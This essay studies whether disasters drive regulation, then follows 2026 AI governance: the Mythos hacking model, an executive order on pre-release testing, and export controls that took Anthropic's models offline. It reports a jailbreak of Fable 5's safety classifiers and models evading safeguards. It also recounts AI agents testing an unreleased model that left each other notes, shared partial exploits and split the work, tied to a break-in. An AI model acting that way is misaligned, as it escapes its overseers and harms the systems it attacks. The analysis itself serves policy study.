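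Governments may respond to disasters with new rules less often than officials believe. In *Physical Safety*, a 2012 report for the Dutch government's scientific council, van Asselt, de Goede and colleagues called this reflex a hypothesis that nobody had properly tested. Politicians and civil servants reported strong pressure to act after incidents, but the record was mixed. A minister tightened the rules after a fireworks depot exploded in Enschede in 2000, but the government later relaxed them. The crash of a Hercules military aircraft in 1996 led to no new legislation. Dutch regulation had grown fairly steadily for thirty years, by about 2% a year, which does not fit well with the idea that disasters drive most of it.

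### Four cases

Together these theories suggest that events determine when a government acts, and that the proposals already drafted determine what it does. Evidence against the first claim would be a major measure that no event prompted, and evidence against the second would be a law that ministers improvised while ignoring a developed proposal.

Four famous cases can't prove such a rule. Carpenter and Sin (2007), in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation*, note that scholars now routinely say new regulatory laws follow tragedies. Anyone who starts from the laws and looks back for a tragedy will miss the tragedies that weren't followed by a law. The cases are more useful for showing where the rule's predictions fail.

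**American drug law, 1938 and 1962.** By the 1930s, the American drug law of 1906 was widely considered obsolete. The first bill to replace it reached the Senate in 1933. To build support, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put on an exhibition of harmful products that were legal to sell, including a radium tonic and an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman. According to FDA's *Part II*, a reporter named the exhibition "The American Chamber of Horrors". Even so, Congress had not passed the bill four years later.

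In September 1937 a Tennessee company, S.E. Massengill, began shipping a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug for bacterial infections. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poison normally used as antifreeze. The company tested the mixture for flavour, appearance and fragrance but not for toxicity, which the law did not require (Ballentine, 1981, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*). More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the product only because the label called it an "elixir" rather than a "solution", and "elixir" wrongly implied that it contained alcohol. President Roosevelt signed a new drug law on 25 June 1938, eight months after the first reports of deaths.

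The timing fits the prediction, and so does most of the law's content, since Congress passed a bill it had already been considering for five years. But the disaster changed the bill as well as getting it passed. Because of the disaster, legislators added a section requiring companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, which became one of the most important parts of the law.

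Congress acted again after another drug disaster in 1962. Thalidomide, a sedative, had caused thousands of birth defects, mainly outside the United States. Few American children were harmed, largely because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had used the 1938 law to hold up the company's application. Senator Estes Kefauver already had a drug bill, which had grown out of hearings about high prices. Newspapers reported Kelsey's story in July, and Congress passed a version of the bill by October. Its best-known provision required companies to prove that their drugs are effective, although thalidomide was an effective sedative and the problem was its safety. The scandal provided the votes for a reform designed mainly to solve a different problem, as Kingdon's theory would predict.

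In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might spread disease. Researchers largely complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California and recommended that most of the work resume with safety precautions matched to the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in June 1976.

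Asilomar counts against the claim about timing, because nobody had been hurt. A warning alone produced a pause and then rules that scientists could lose their funding for ignoring. It fits the prediction about content well, since the NIH built on what the scientists had drafted. Congress considered several bills on the subject in the following years and passed none, which suggests that legislators may need an event more than a funding agency does.

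The people who proposed the pause in 1974 included researchers who would otherwise have done the experiments. The field was small and depended heavily on public money, and the biotechnology industry barely existed. The signatories of the 2023 letter asked companies competing for an enormous market to pause, and no government agency could cut off those companies' funds.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. The United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978 without waiting for a disaster. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised cooperation but set no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a severe seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. On 16 September 1987 governments agreed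 in the Montreal Protocol to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

How well this fits depends on whether the ozone hole was a focusing event. Its discovery was sudden and suggested future harm, but there were no identifiable victims, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had firmly established that CFCs caused the hole. Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation, later played down its influence on the talks. The hole probably increased public pressure on a process already under way, which would match Birkland's revised view that events can speed up existing trends. The American ban on CFC sprays is a clearer exception, because it came years before anyone knew about the hole.

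The content of the Montreal Protocol fits better, because negotiators had been arguing over rival draft controls for years. They also had advantages that AI negotiators lack. Few companies made CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, supported international limits in 1986 and expected to sell substitutes. The treaty required regular reviews of the science, and in 1990 governments tightened it to a complete phase-out.

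In May 1991, after several other dog attacks had made the news, a pit bull terrier mauled a six-year-old girl, Rucksana Khan, in Bradford. Within days, Britain's Home Secretary, Kenneth Baker, promised a ban. The House of Commons dealt with the bill in one day in June, and it became law as the Dangerous Dogs Act on 25 July, about ten weeks after the attack. The Act banned four types of dog bred for fighting, including the pit bull.

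This case fits the claim about timing as well as any, but it contradicts the prediction about content. Animal welfare groups had campaigned for years for a national system of dog registration, but MPs had rejected it in 1990, and ministers still opposed it and banned certain types of dog instead. The pit bull was not a recognised pedigree breed in Britain, so courts spent years arguing about whether particular dogs looked enough like one. The law also required courts to order banned dogs destroyed in most cases, until Parliament gave them more discretion in 1997. Hospital admissions for dog bites in England more than doubled between 1998 and 2018. They might have risen further without the ban, but it never covered most breeds.

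The act is a standard example of hasty law, and the ban, which addressed the kind of dog in the news, deserves that reputation. A clause addressing the behaviour that injures people has aged better. This clause made it an offence to let a dog of any breed be dangerously out of control in a public place, and Parliament extended it to private property in 2014.

The prediction therefore needs two changes. First, governments can act on a warning alone when only a few people must change their behaviour and those people either depend on public money or have a substitute to sell. Second, a drafted proposal has little influence if the people in office have already rejected it, and they may instead improvise a response based on the details of the latest incident.

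One suggested remedy for hasty law is to wait. Trappenburg and Schiffelers, in *How to escape the vicious circle*, favour a considered, unhurried response to incidents. A study by the Dutch Christian Democrats' research bureau, quoted by van Asselt and colleagues, proposed a six-month cooling-off period. Waiting might have produced a better dog law, but if Kingdon is right about how quickly attention moves on, it might also have produced no law at all. The American drug law suggests that a better way to avoid haste is to do most of the slow work before a disaster, as Congress had done.

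### Would a warning shot help?

People who worry about AI often discuss a "warning shot", meaning a limited disaster or near miss that reveals a larger danger while there is still time to prevent it. Some expect one to lead to good rules. They argue that forecasts of catastrophe have had little effect because they are abstract, and that a serious accident would give politicians a motive to act. The 1938 drug law and the Oil Pollution Act are good precedents. Proposals for AI rules are also much further developed than they were in 2023, and Congress could quickly pass the emergency power and audit rules in the FRONTIER Act if political opinion shifted.

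But politicians could misread the event. When the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in October 1957, many Americans concluded that they were losing a technological race. Within a year Congress had created NASA and put large sums into science education. The government used the urgency and money to move faster. An AI disaster could likewise speed up AI development if officials blamed it on a foreign rival, or decided that the best defence was a more powerful American model.

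People would interpret an AI disaster in many different ways. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three texts, each representing a different camp in the AI debate. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, wants an international halt or strict limits on AI development. The investor Marc Andreessen treats regulation as an obstacle to progress. The Distributed AI Research Institute is most concerned with current harm to marginalised communities. One text per camp is a small sample, but it is enough to show how hard it would be to agree on what a disaster meant. Suppose an AI agent shut down a chain of hospitals. The first camp could call it a step towards losing control, the second could demand better defensive AI, and the third could ask why hospitals had come to depend on such systems. This disagreement would make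 the politics more like those of school shootings than those of oil spills.

A warning shot could also go largely unnoticed. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even COVID-19 was not a focusing event in the strict sense, because it developed over months, spread across the world and did not surprise experts. It still dominated the agenda, but it also killed millions of people. Evidence about AI also tends to accumulate gradually, through test results and new model releases. An attack carried out with AI may look like any other attack until investigators work out how it was done, and a company may be the only one that knows about a dangerous failure in its own laboratory. Even a warning that everyone notices could turn out to be a false alarm, which may make people less willing to believe the next one.

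The most worrying objection is that governments may no longer be able to do much by the time the warning shot comes. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) considers how they could lose the ability to restrain AI even if they all wanted to. Barnett, who works at MIRI, envisions a form of restraint in which states would prohibit training above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, and restrict research that would let developers get around the limit. Rival states would verify one another's compliance.

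Such a plan works only while training a dangerous model takes a lot of computing power in places that governments can find. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over three years, that compounds to a factor of 27 to 216,000. The range is so wide that nobody could say with confidence how long a limit would remain useful. Chips are also spreading to more countries, and researchers are learning to train a model across many small sites.

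Controlling a model after training is even harder. A developer might need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but only a few to run it. The parameters of the best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Even if a company deleted a dangerous model, it could not prove to a rival government that no copies remained. Barnett lists fifteen developments that would make restraint harder and classes five as almost impossible to reverse. Two of these five concern better training methods, and three concern the creation or release of dangerous models.

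He finds no clear "point of no return" that governments could use to decide when to act, so he recommends acting early. He says governments should track chips, keep chip production concentrated in a few places, develop ways to monitor how chips are used, require companies to report on their models' abilities, and build trust between the United States and China. These steps would preserve the option of stopping AI development without stopping it now.

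MIRI already wants development halted, so it has an interest in the conclusion that time is short. The argument also depends on how much certainty a government demands, and Barnett concedes that comprehensive monitoring matters less to governments that would accept considerably lower levels of safety. An invisible deadline is a reason to act early in any year, so it doesn't help a government decide how much to spend or give up now. Barnett describes the costs of his proposals as relatively small. That is plausible for reporting duties, but less so for his suggestion that states limit direct purchases of AI chips by small buyers, who would have to rent computing power from large companies instead.

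Still, Barnett's distinction between what can and can't be reversed clarifies the dispute over warning shots. He counts states' refusal to accept inspections as reversible, and thinks leaders might change their minds if they feared a race to catastrophe. A warning shot could create that fear, but governments still could not recall a model that people had already copied. According to Ballentine, FDA inspectors in 1937 recovered more than 234 of the 240 gallons of a poisonous elixir by following sales slips and shipping records from one drugstore to the next. They could do this because every bottle was a physical object and somebody had usually written down where it went.

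## How a hacking capability led to pre-release testing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model with unusual hacking ability, and withheld it from the public. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes how the model, working on its own, found and exploited "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in every major operating system and web browser. It also combined several flaws into a single attack. Anthropic shared the model only with selected organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. The company called this Project Glasswing and offered up to $100 million in usage credits for the model.

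Mythos was an unusual focusing event because it had harmed nobody, and because Anthropic knew of the danger first and chose when to announce it. Under Birkland's definition, officials and the public learn of a focusing event at almost the same time. The announcement was another warning from a company with a product to sell, but outsiders could check the evidence, since engineers could confirm the flaws and patch them. Officials also wanted the model for themselves, and they could see a way to respond to the warning, which they could not with the 2023 extinction statement.

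### The White House changes course

The administration had little reason to trust a safety warning from Anthropic. Vice President JD Vance had told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the future would be won "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Relations with the company itself were even worse. According to Klare, Anthropic insisted in contract talks in February 2026 that the Defense Department not use its Claude models to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which essentially barred it from federal contracts, and the two sides went to court.

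Within ten days of the Mythos announcement, officials were negotiating to use the model inside the federal government, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attended a meeting at the White House on 17 April. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) and the administration's statement both linked the meeting to collaboration on AI. Britain's AI Security Institute had meanwhile tested Mythos and found it a "step up" from earlier models, according to Fortune (2026). The institute expected other developers to build models with the same abilities.

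At the end of April the White House objected to Anthropic's plan to add roughly 70 organisations to the 50 or so that had access through Glasswing. Security was one reason. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*, David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, and other officials also believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, and feared that more users would leave less for the government. The account rests on unnamed officials, and Anthropic declined to comment, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. If the account is accurate, the government was already influencing who could use a frontier model, without any published rule, and partly to protect its own access.

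More formal plans soon followed. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director discussed having the Pentagon lead safety tests of models for federal, state and local government, as Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reported. On 5 May the Department of Commerce announced that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the government test their models. Some officials wanted the government to see every new model before its release but have no power to block it, and the White House eventually adopted a policy close to this.

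Mythos was one of several causes. Klare also mentions evidence of AI models getting around their safeguards, and the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic over who sets the terms of military use. Those concerns had not produced a plan for testing models before release, but the hacking announcement led to one within a month.

### How large the jump was

Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported on 20 May that some security specialists thought the wider reaction to Mythos was overblown. Others pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, which seemed about as good at hacking as Mythos, and no catastrophe had followed.

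Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) is the fullest review of the public evidence. An attacker has to find a flaw and then build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. The review treats these as separate skills. To measure skill at building exploits, Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some sceptics had seen no difference between the two models because they looked at results for an early version of Mythos, or at benchmarks on which both models scored close to the maximum.

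The evidence on finding flaws is much less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, records of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 average by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search for flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones with the same money. Mythos found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms in curl, heavily audited software that its maintainers had already scanned with several AI tools. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos improved on them mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious.

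Anthropic had not invented the danger, but half of its claim was much better supported than the other half. If the trend continued, ordinary progress would also erase the seven-month lead, bringing other models to the same level by about November 2026 (full interval July 2026 to May 2027). Restricting Mythos alone could therefore give defenders only some months, which is a good argument for a process that covers every developer. However, the White House settled on its process nine days before the review appeared.

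### The order that Trump cancelled and then signed

On 19 May the National Cyber Director's office briefed OpenAI, Anthropic, the smaller developer Reflection AI and other companies on a planned executive order, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026). The draft invited developers to give the government up to 90 days of access to their most capable models. The next day the White House invited the heads of the leading companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May. It called off the ceremony about three hours before the start, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

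*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks, by then a former White House official, telephoned Trump that morning and, in one official's words, "derailed it". He reportedly passed on an industry worry that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system, slow American developers and let China take the lead. Trump told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and did not want to endanger the American lead. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had also lobbied against the order overnight.

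Lennett reports that Sacks dismissed the draft as "just something doomers wanted", while Frazier and Rozenshtein attribute the remark to an unnamed source explaining Trump's decision. The label fit poorly, because the draft consisted mostly of instructions for federal agencies to secure their own networks.

The opponents had better arguments than the label. One was that a company that waited 90 days would ship later than a rival that did not. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, noted that developers had recently released six models in three months, and government testers might not have kept up. On the other side, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and more than 60 allied figures had urged him days before the planned ceremony to make testing compulsory, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed.

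Trump signed it in private on 2 June, twelve days after cancelling the ceremony. The lobbying firm BGR found two notable changes from the draft. The final version cut the 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had asked for 14, and formally added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials to be consulted. Sean Cooksey, a BGR director who had been Vance's counsel, judged that Sacks had won the battle over timing but "lost the war". That seems right about the text. Because a draft was already finished, Trump's staff had to change little more than the number of days once he changed his mind.

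### What section 3 of the order provides

Executive Order 14409 set most of its early deadlines for agencies defending government systems. It also created a Treasury-led clearinghouse to coordinate finding software flaws and distributing patches. Section 3 dealt with new models and gave officials 60 days to work out the details.

Under clause (a), they must develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The law firm Ropes & Gray stresses in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that this puts an intelligence agency in charge instead of a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes the government's existing AI testers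 at CAISI. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development meets the definition, and can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days. The developer can also work with the government to choose "trusted partners", who get the model early so they can better secure critical infrastructure such as power and banking.

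In the text that the White House issued, the 30 days run before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners". Many accounts get this wrong. Breaking Defense (2026) described the period as running before "publication", and Klare likewise wrote of a review before public release. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out the mistake and why it matters. Suppose a developer hands over a model on 1 March and allows the full 30 days. On 31 March it may give the model to the trusted partners, perhaps a bank and a maker of operating systems. The public might get the model in April, in September or never, because the order puts no limit on this second stage. The order also doesn't define a trusted partner or set a deadline for the NSA to decide whether a model is covered.

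Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for new models. Just Security argues that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a system without a statute anyway. The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under section 3, and section 5 preserves every power that agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after the signing, the Department of Commerce used one of those powers, export control, to force Anthropic's newest models offline.

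### The unpublished August framework

By late June, before the voluntary framework existed, officials were already pressing Meta to submit its models for review, according to *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026). On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". OpenAI launched the model broadly after the administration gave what Axios described as a green light on 8 July. During the same weeks, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on the models it had examined, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

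The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the framework on time. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, staff went through the framework with selected companies, including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The White House decided not to publish it. The order had classified the hacking benchmark but not the framework. An official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" information to everyone merely because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

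Outsiders know about the framework through people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source and state of the art and must pose national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. Several offices share the review. Officials asked companies to submit nearly finished models instead of early versions. They would keep the models in high-security environments and log everyone who used them.

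Access by "employees" would also be limited during the 30 days. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, takes this to mean the developer's own staff, which would be a significant new restriction on how companies use their models internally. It could equally mean government employees, since the order calls for protection against insiders while the government has access. Without the document, outsiders cannot tell which reading is right, or whether the framework keeps the order's two-stage timetable or has turned the 30 days into a wait before general release, as much of the press coverage implies.

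Open-weight models are exempt from pre-release testing, and the framework reportedly includes a promise not to restrict them after release. The exemption spares small developers the burden of testing, and the government could hardly expect Chinese companies to volunteer their models. But nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after release, even an American one, so the exemption removes testing where a mistake would be permanent.

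Not all smaller companies welcomed the framework. Some told Nolan that customers might come to prefer closed models that looked "government-approved", and some were unsure whether they could submit an open model if they wanted to. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that firms left out of the briefing might decline to take part because they knew too little about the framework. In September, 28 organisations from left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked Trump to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, summarised their complaint as being about competition as well as openness, since the largest developers had read the rules and most of their rivals had not. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many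 Open Questions*, listed what remained unknown, including whether developers could still share models with foreign governments.

### Secrecy, consent and pressure

There is a reasonable case for keeping part of this secret. A developer that knew the test questions could train a model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn from them what the NSA can detect. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified. But she points out that American export rules have for decades stated publicly what triggers a control, such as the length of an encryption key, while the government keeps its assessment methods secret. Officials could similarly publish the kinds of AI ability that lead to a review. They could also disclose how long a review can last and how they choose trusted partners without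 compromising the tests.

The voluntary approach also has practical merits. It needs no new statute, so officials could begin within weeks and change the terms as models change. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in May for voluntary testing through CAISI, saying that any compulsory checkpoint would become a political tool for whichever administration inherited it. Frazier and Rozenshtein supported the draft order because, they wrote, a government with no settled process would get access through back channels and then improvise under pressure when a serious attack came.

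Critics reply that companies can't really refuse. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, argues that early access, the action against Anthropic and the approval of GPT-5.6 together amount to licensing, though no single step does. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party and has partisan reasons to distrust Trump, but it accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a model. It worries that officials could favour friendly companies or secretly demand changes to what a model will say. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which usually opposes regulation, also calls the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

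Senator Bernie Sanders, by contrast, complained that the order was voluntary and did almost nothing to protect Americans. He and Thierer can both be right, because the order requires very little of developers, but a company that has seen the government shut down a competitor's models will think hard before refusing a request. OpenAI's reluctant compliance in June is the best evidence for this, although one case of compliance can't show how the government would treat a refusal. Companies under this pressure also lack the protections that make a licensing system tolerable, such as published criteria, a deadline and an appeal.

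### How the process does on the five tests

The process does only slightly better than an emergency order on the first test, which is whether a standard exists before the case arises. A developer can ask about a model before finishing it, but cannot look up the threshold and plan around it. Its researchers may not have the security clearance to be told what the threshold is.

It fails the second test, which is whether reasons and evidence are on record. Secrecy would be easier to defend if a judge or a congressional committee routinely reviewed the decisions in private, but the order does not require this. The pause in CAISI's reports also removed one of the few public sources of evidence. De Mooy proposes publishing yearly statistics on how many models officials have reviewed, how long the reviews took and what the results were, which would not reveal anything about the tests.

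The testing process covers only some comparable systems. It is open to every developer of closed models, which makes it fairer than objecting to one company's list of customers. But a model whose developer publishes its parameters can be treated differently from a closed model with the same hacking ability, even though the published model is harder to control.

Early access does best on the fourth test, lowering the risk behind the warning, as long as the warning is about hacking. If officials and trusted partners find and repair serious security flaws during that period, attackers who later get the model will have fewer to exploit. It is unclear whether 30 days is enough. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, asked what intelligence agencies would do in that time to make a model safer, and the administration has not answered publicly.

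The fifth test is whether those affected can contest a measure and whether it lasts. Section 5 of the order gives no one an enforceable right, and no source describes a way to appeal under the framework. The process did outlast the first wave of attention, and officials finished their work four months after the Mythos announcement. But it rests on an executive order, so Trump or a successor could end it quickly. The main attempt in Congress to fix this is the FRONTIER Act, which would write oversight into law.

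### Loss of control falls outside the trigger

Because the order measures only hacking, it leaves out most of what people mean when they warn about losing control of AI. Hacking skill matters to loss of control because a model that can break into computers has more ways to escape restrictions. But a benchmark of ability does not measure the other two conditions that Bengio and colleagues identify, a harmful propensity and an opportunity to act on it. The NSA's threshold would therefore cover a model that hacks well and reliably follows instructions, but not one that deceives its developers and is mediocre at hacking.

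The August framework refers to "national security risks", which may be broader than the order's wording and could let officials look at other dangers. But the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* criticised the leaked contents for missing central safety concerns, and there is no public sign that testing under the framework covers deception or evasion of oversight.

The tests also come late, because officials ask for models that are nearly ready to launch. By then, the developer has been using them internally, sometimes for months. Nolan recounts how OpenAI's security researchers traced a break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to events that began in early May. AI agents evaluating an unreleased model had struggled with security tasks and started leaving notes for one another in an internal software repository. They then shared partial exploits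 and divided up the work. A review in the last weeks before launch could reveal that a model was capable of this, but it would come too late to prevent an incident during the developer's earlier testing.

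## How the US government shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. Both run on the same underlying model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Fable 5 was for general use and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever applied. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few vetted partners for defensive security work. Much of Fable 5's protection came from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking attempts.

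According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past these safeguards before the launch, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. The company thought that someone eventually would, and that narrow jailbreaks were possible against every developer's safeguards.

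Some officials had already lost trust in Anthropic by then. Herrera and Nolan (2026) recount in *The week that changed AI* that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas, for access to Mythos, and that Anthropic then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. According to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the administration threatened export controls over a partner of this kind, but a source close to Anthropic said the company had revoked the partner's access without any such threat. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

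### Amazon's report and the Commerce Department's letter

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. In the week of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards and obtained information that could help in a cyberattack. Herrera and Nolan report that Amazon promptly told Anthropic, and that the news reached the top of the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about something else when he mentioned the finding. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the bypass that day, but added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models.

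Other reports make it sound less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the new model. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

Accounts of what happened on Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said officials called at 1pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", but gave no further details. Dario Amodei argued in calls with senior officials that the bypass was narrow. Bessent reportedly told him he was making a bad decision.

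A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reached Anthropic at 5:21pm Washington time. Bloomberg obtained a copy, which News Times (2026) described. Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, anywhere in the world. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Both models were offline by about 10pm.

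### How a ban on foreign nationals reached everyone

Lutnick imposed a licence requirement for any "foreign person" rather than a general shutdown. In export law, that term includes everyone who is neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to such a person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Anthropic therefore could not comply just by blocking internet addresses abroad. It would also have had to block foreign persons in the United States, such as a Canadian working in Chicago, and some of its own engineers.

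Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that many people also use a model through another company's software, such as a sales platform or a coding tool that sends requests to Claude automatically. In those cases, Anthropic might know which business held the account but not the citizenship of the employee using it. Anthropic decided it could comply only by disabling both models for everyone.

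It is unclear whether Lutnick foresaw this. But if Anthropic's source is right about the 1pm call, officials had already demanded that both models come down, and the letter had that effect a few hours later.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington over the weekend. By Tuesday 16 June the talks had ended without an agreement, according to Herrera and Nolan. Reports that access returned on 18 June are wrong. Herrera and Nolan were still describing the models as unavailable that evening, and four members of the House of Representatives referred to the model's "continued unavailability" in a letter to Lutnick the same day.

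Cybersecurity professionals made the first organised objection. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, led an open letter urging the administration to reverse the restrictions. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) counted more than 40 signatories by Sunday evening, including executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, and HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) later reported more than 80. The signatories argued that the order took the best tools away from defenders while attackers could get the same abilities from other models, some of them Chinese. Stamos said Fable 5 had alarmed the White House because it could produce a "proof of concept", which demonstrates that a flaw is real. Defenders also use these demonstrations. According to Stamos, only the restricted Mythos models could turn them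 into fully autonomous attacks.

Security professionals had an interest in getting the models back, and most of the signatories presumably knew Amazon's report only from public descriptions. Their expertise counts for more on what defenders generally need than on whether this bypass was harmless.

The House letter came from two Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, and two Republicans, Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked Lutnick to answer twelve questions by 26 June, including what evidence he had, whether his department had tested comparable models against the same standard, when officials first told Anthropic of their concern, and what would persuade him to lift the controls. On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to throw out the order (The Next Web, 2026).

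The order also cut off users in allied countries. Nolan quotes politicians in France and Britain who took it as proof that their countries needed AI that the US government could not switch off. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, thought they were reading too much into the order. He said it might reflect a legitimate security concern or a disproportionate response, but he did not see it as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe.

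Lutnick loosened the controls in a second letter on 26 June. The letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Naming organisations removed the need to check each user's nationality. It also meant that Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, while Fable 5 stayed offline.

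On 30 June Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on both models. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes his letter to Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 was again available to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still negotiating with the government about access for its other partners.

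### What the evidence can settle

David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had lobbied against the executive order, gave the administration's side in a post on X on 13 June. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes the post's main claims. Officials anonymously made other claims, and Anthropic disputed most of them.

| Question | Administration | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | A "highly credible trusted partner" had found a jailbreak that Sacks linked to the "operability of a cyber weapon" | It was narrow and gave no access to abilities unique to Mythos |
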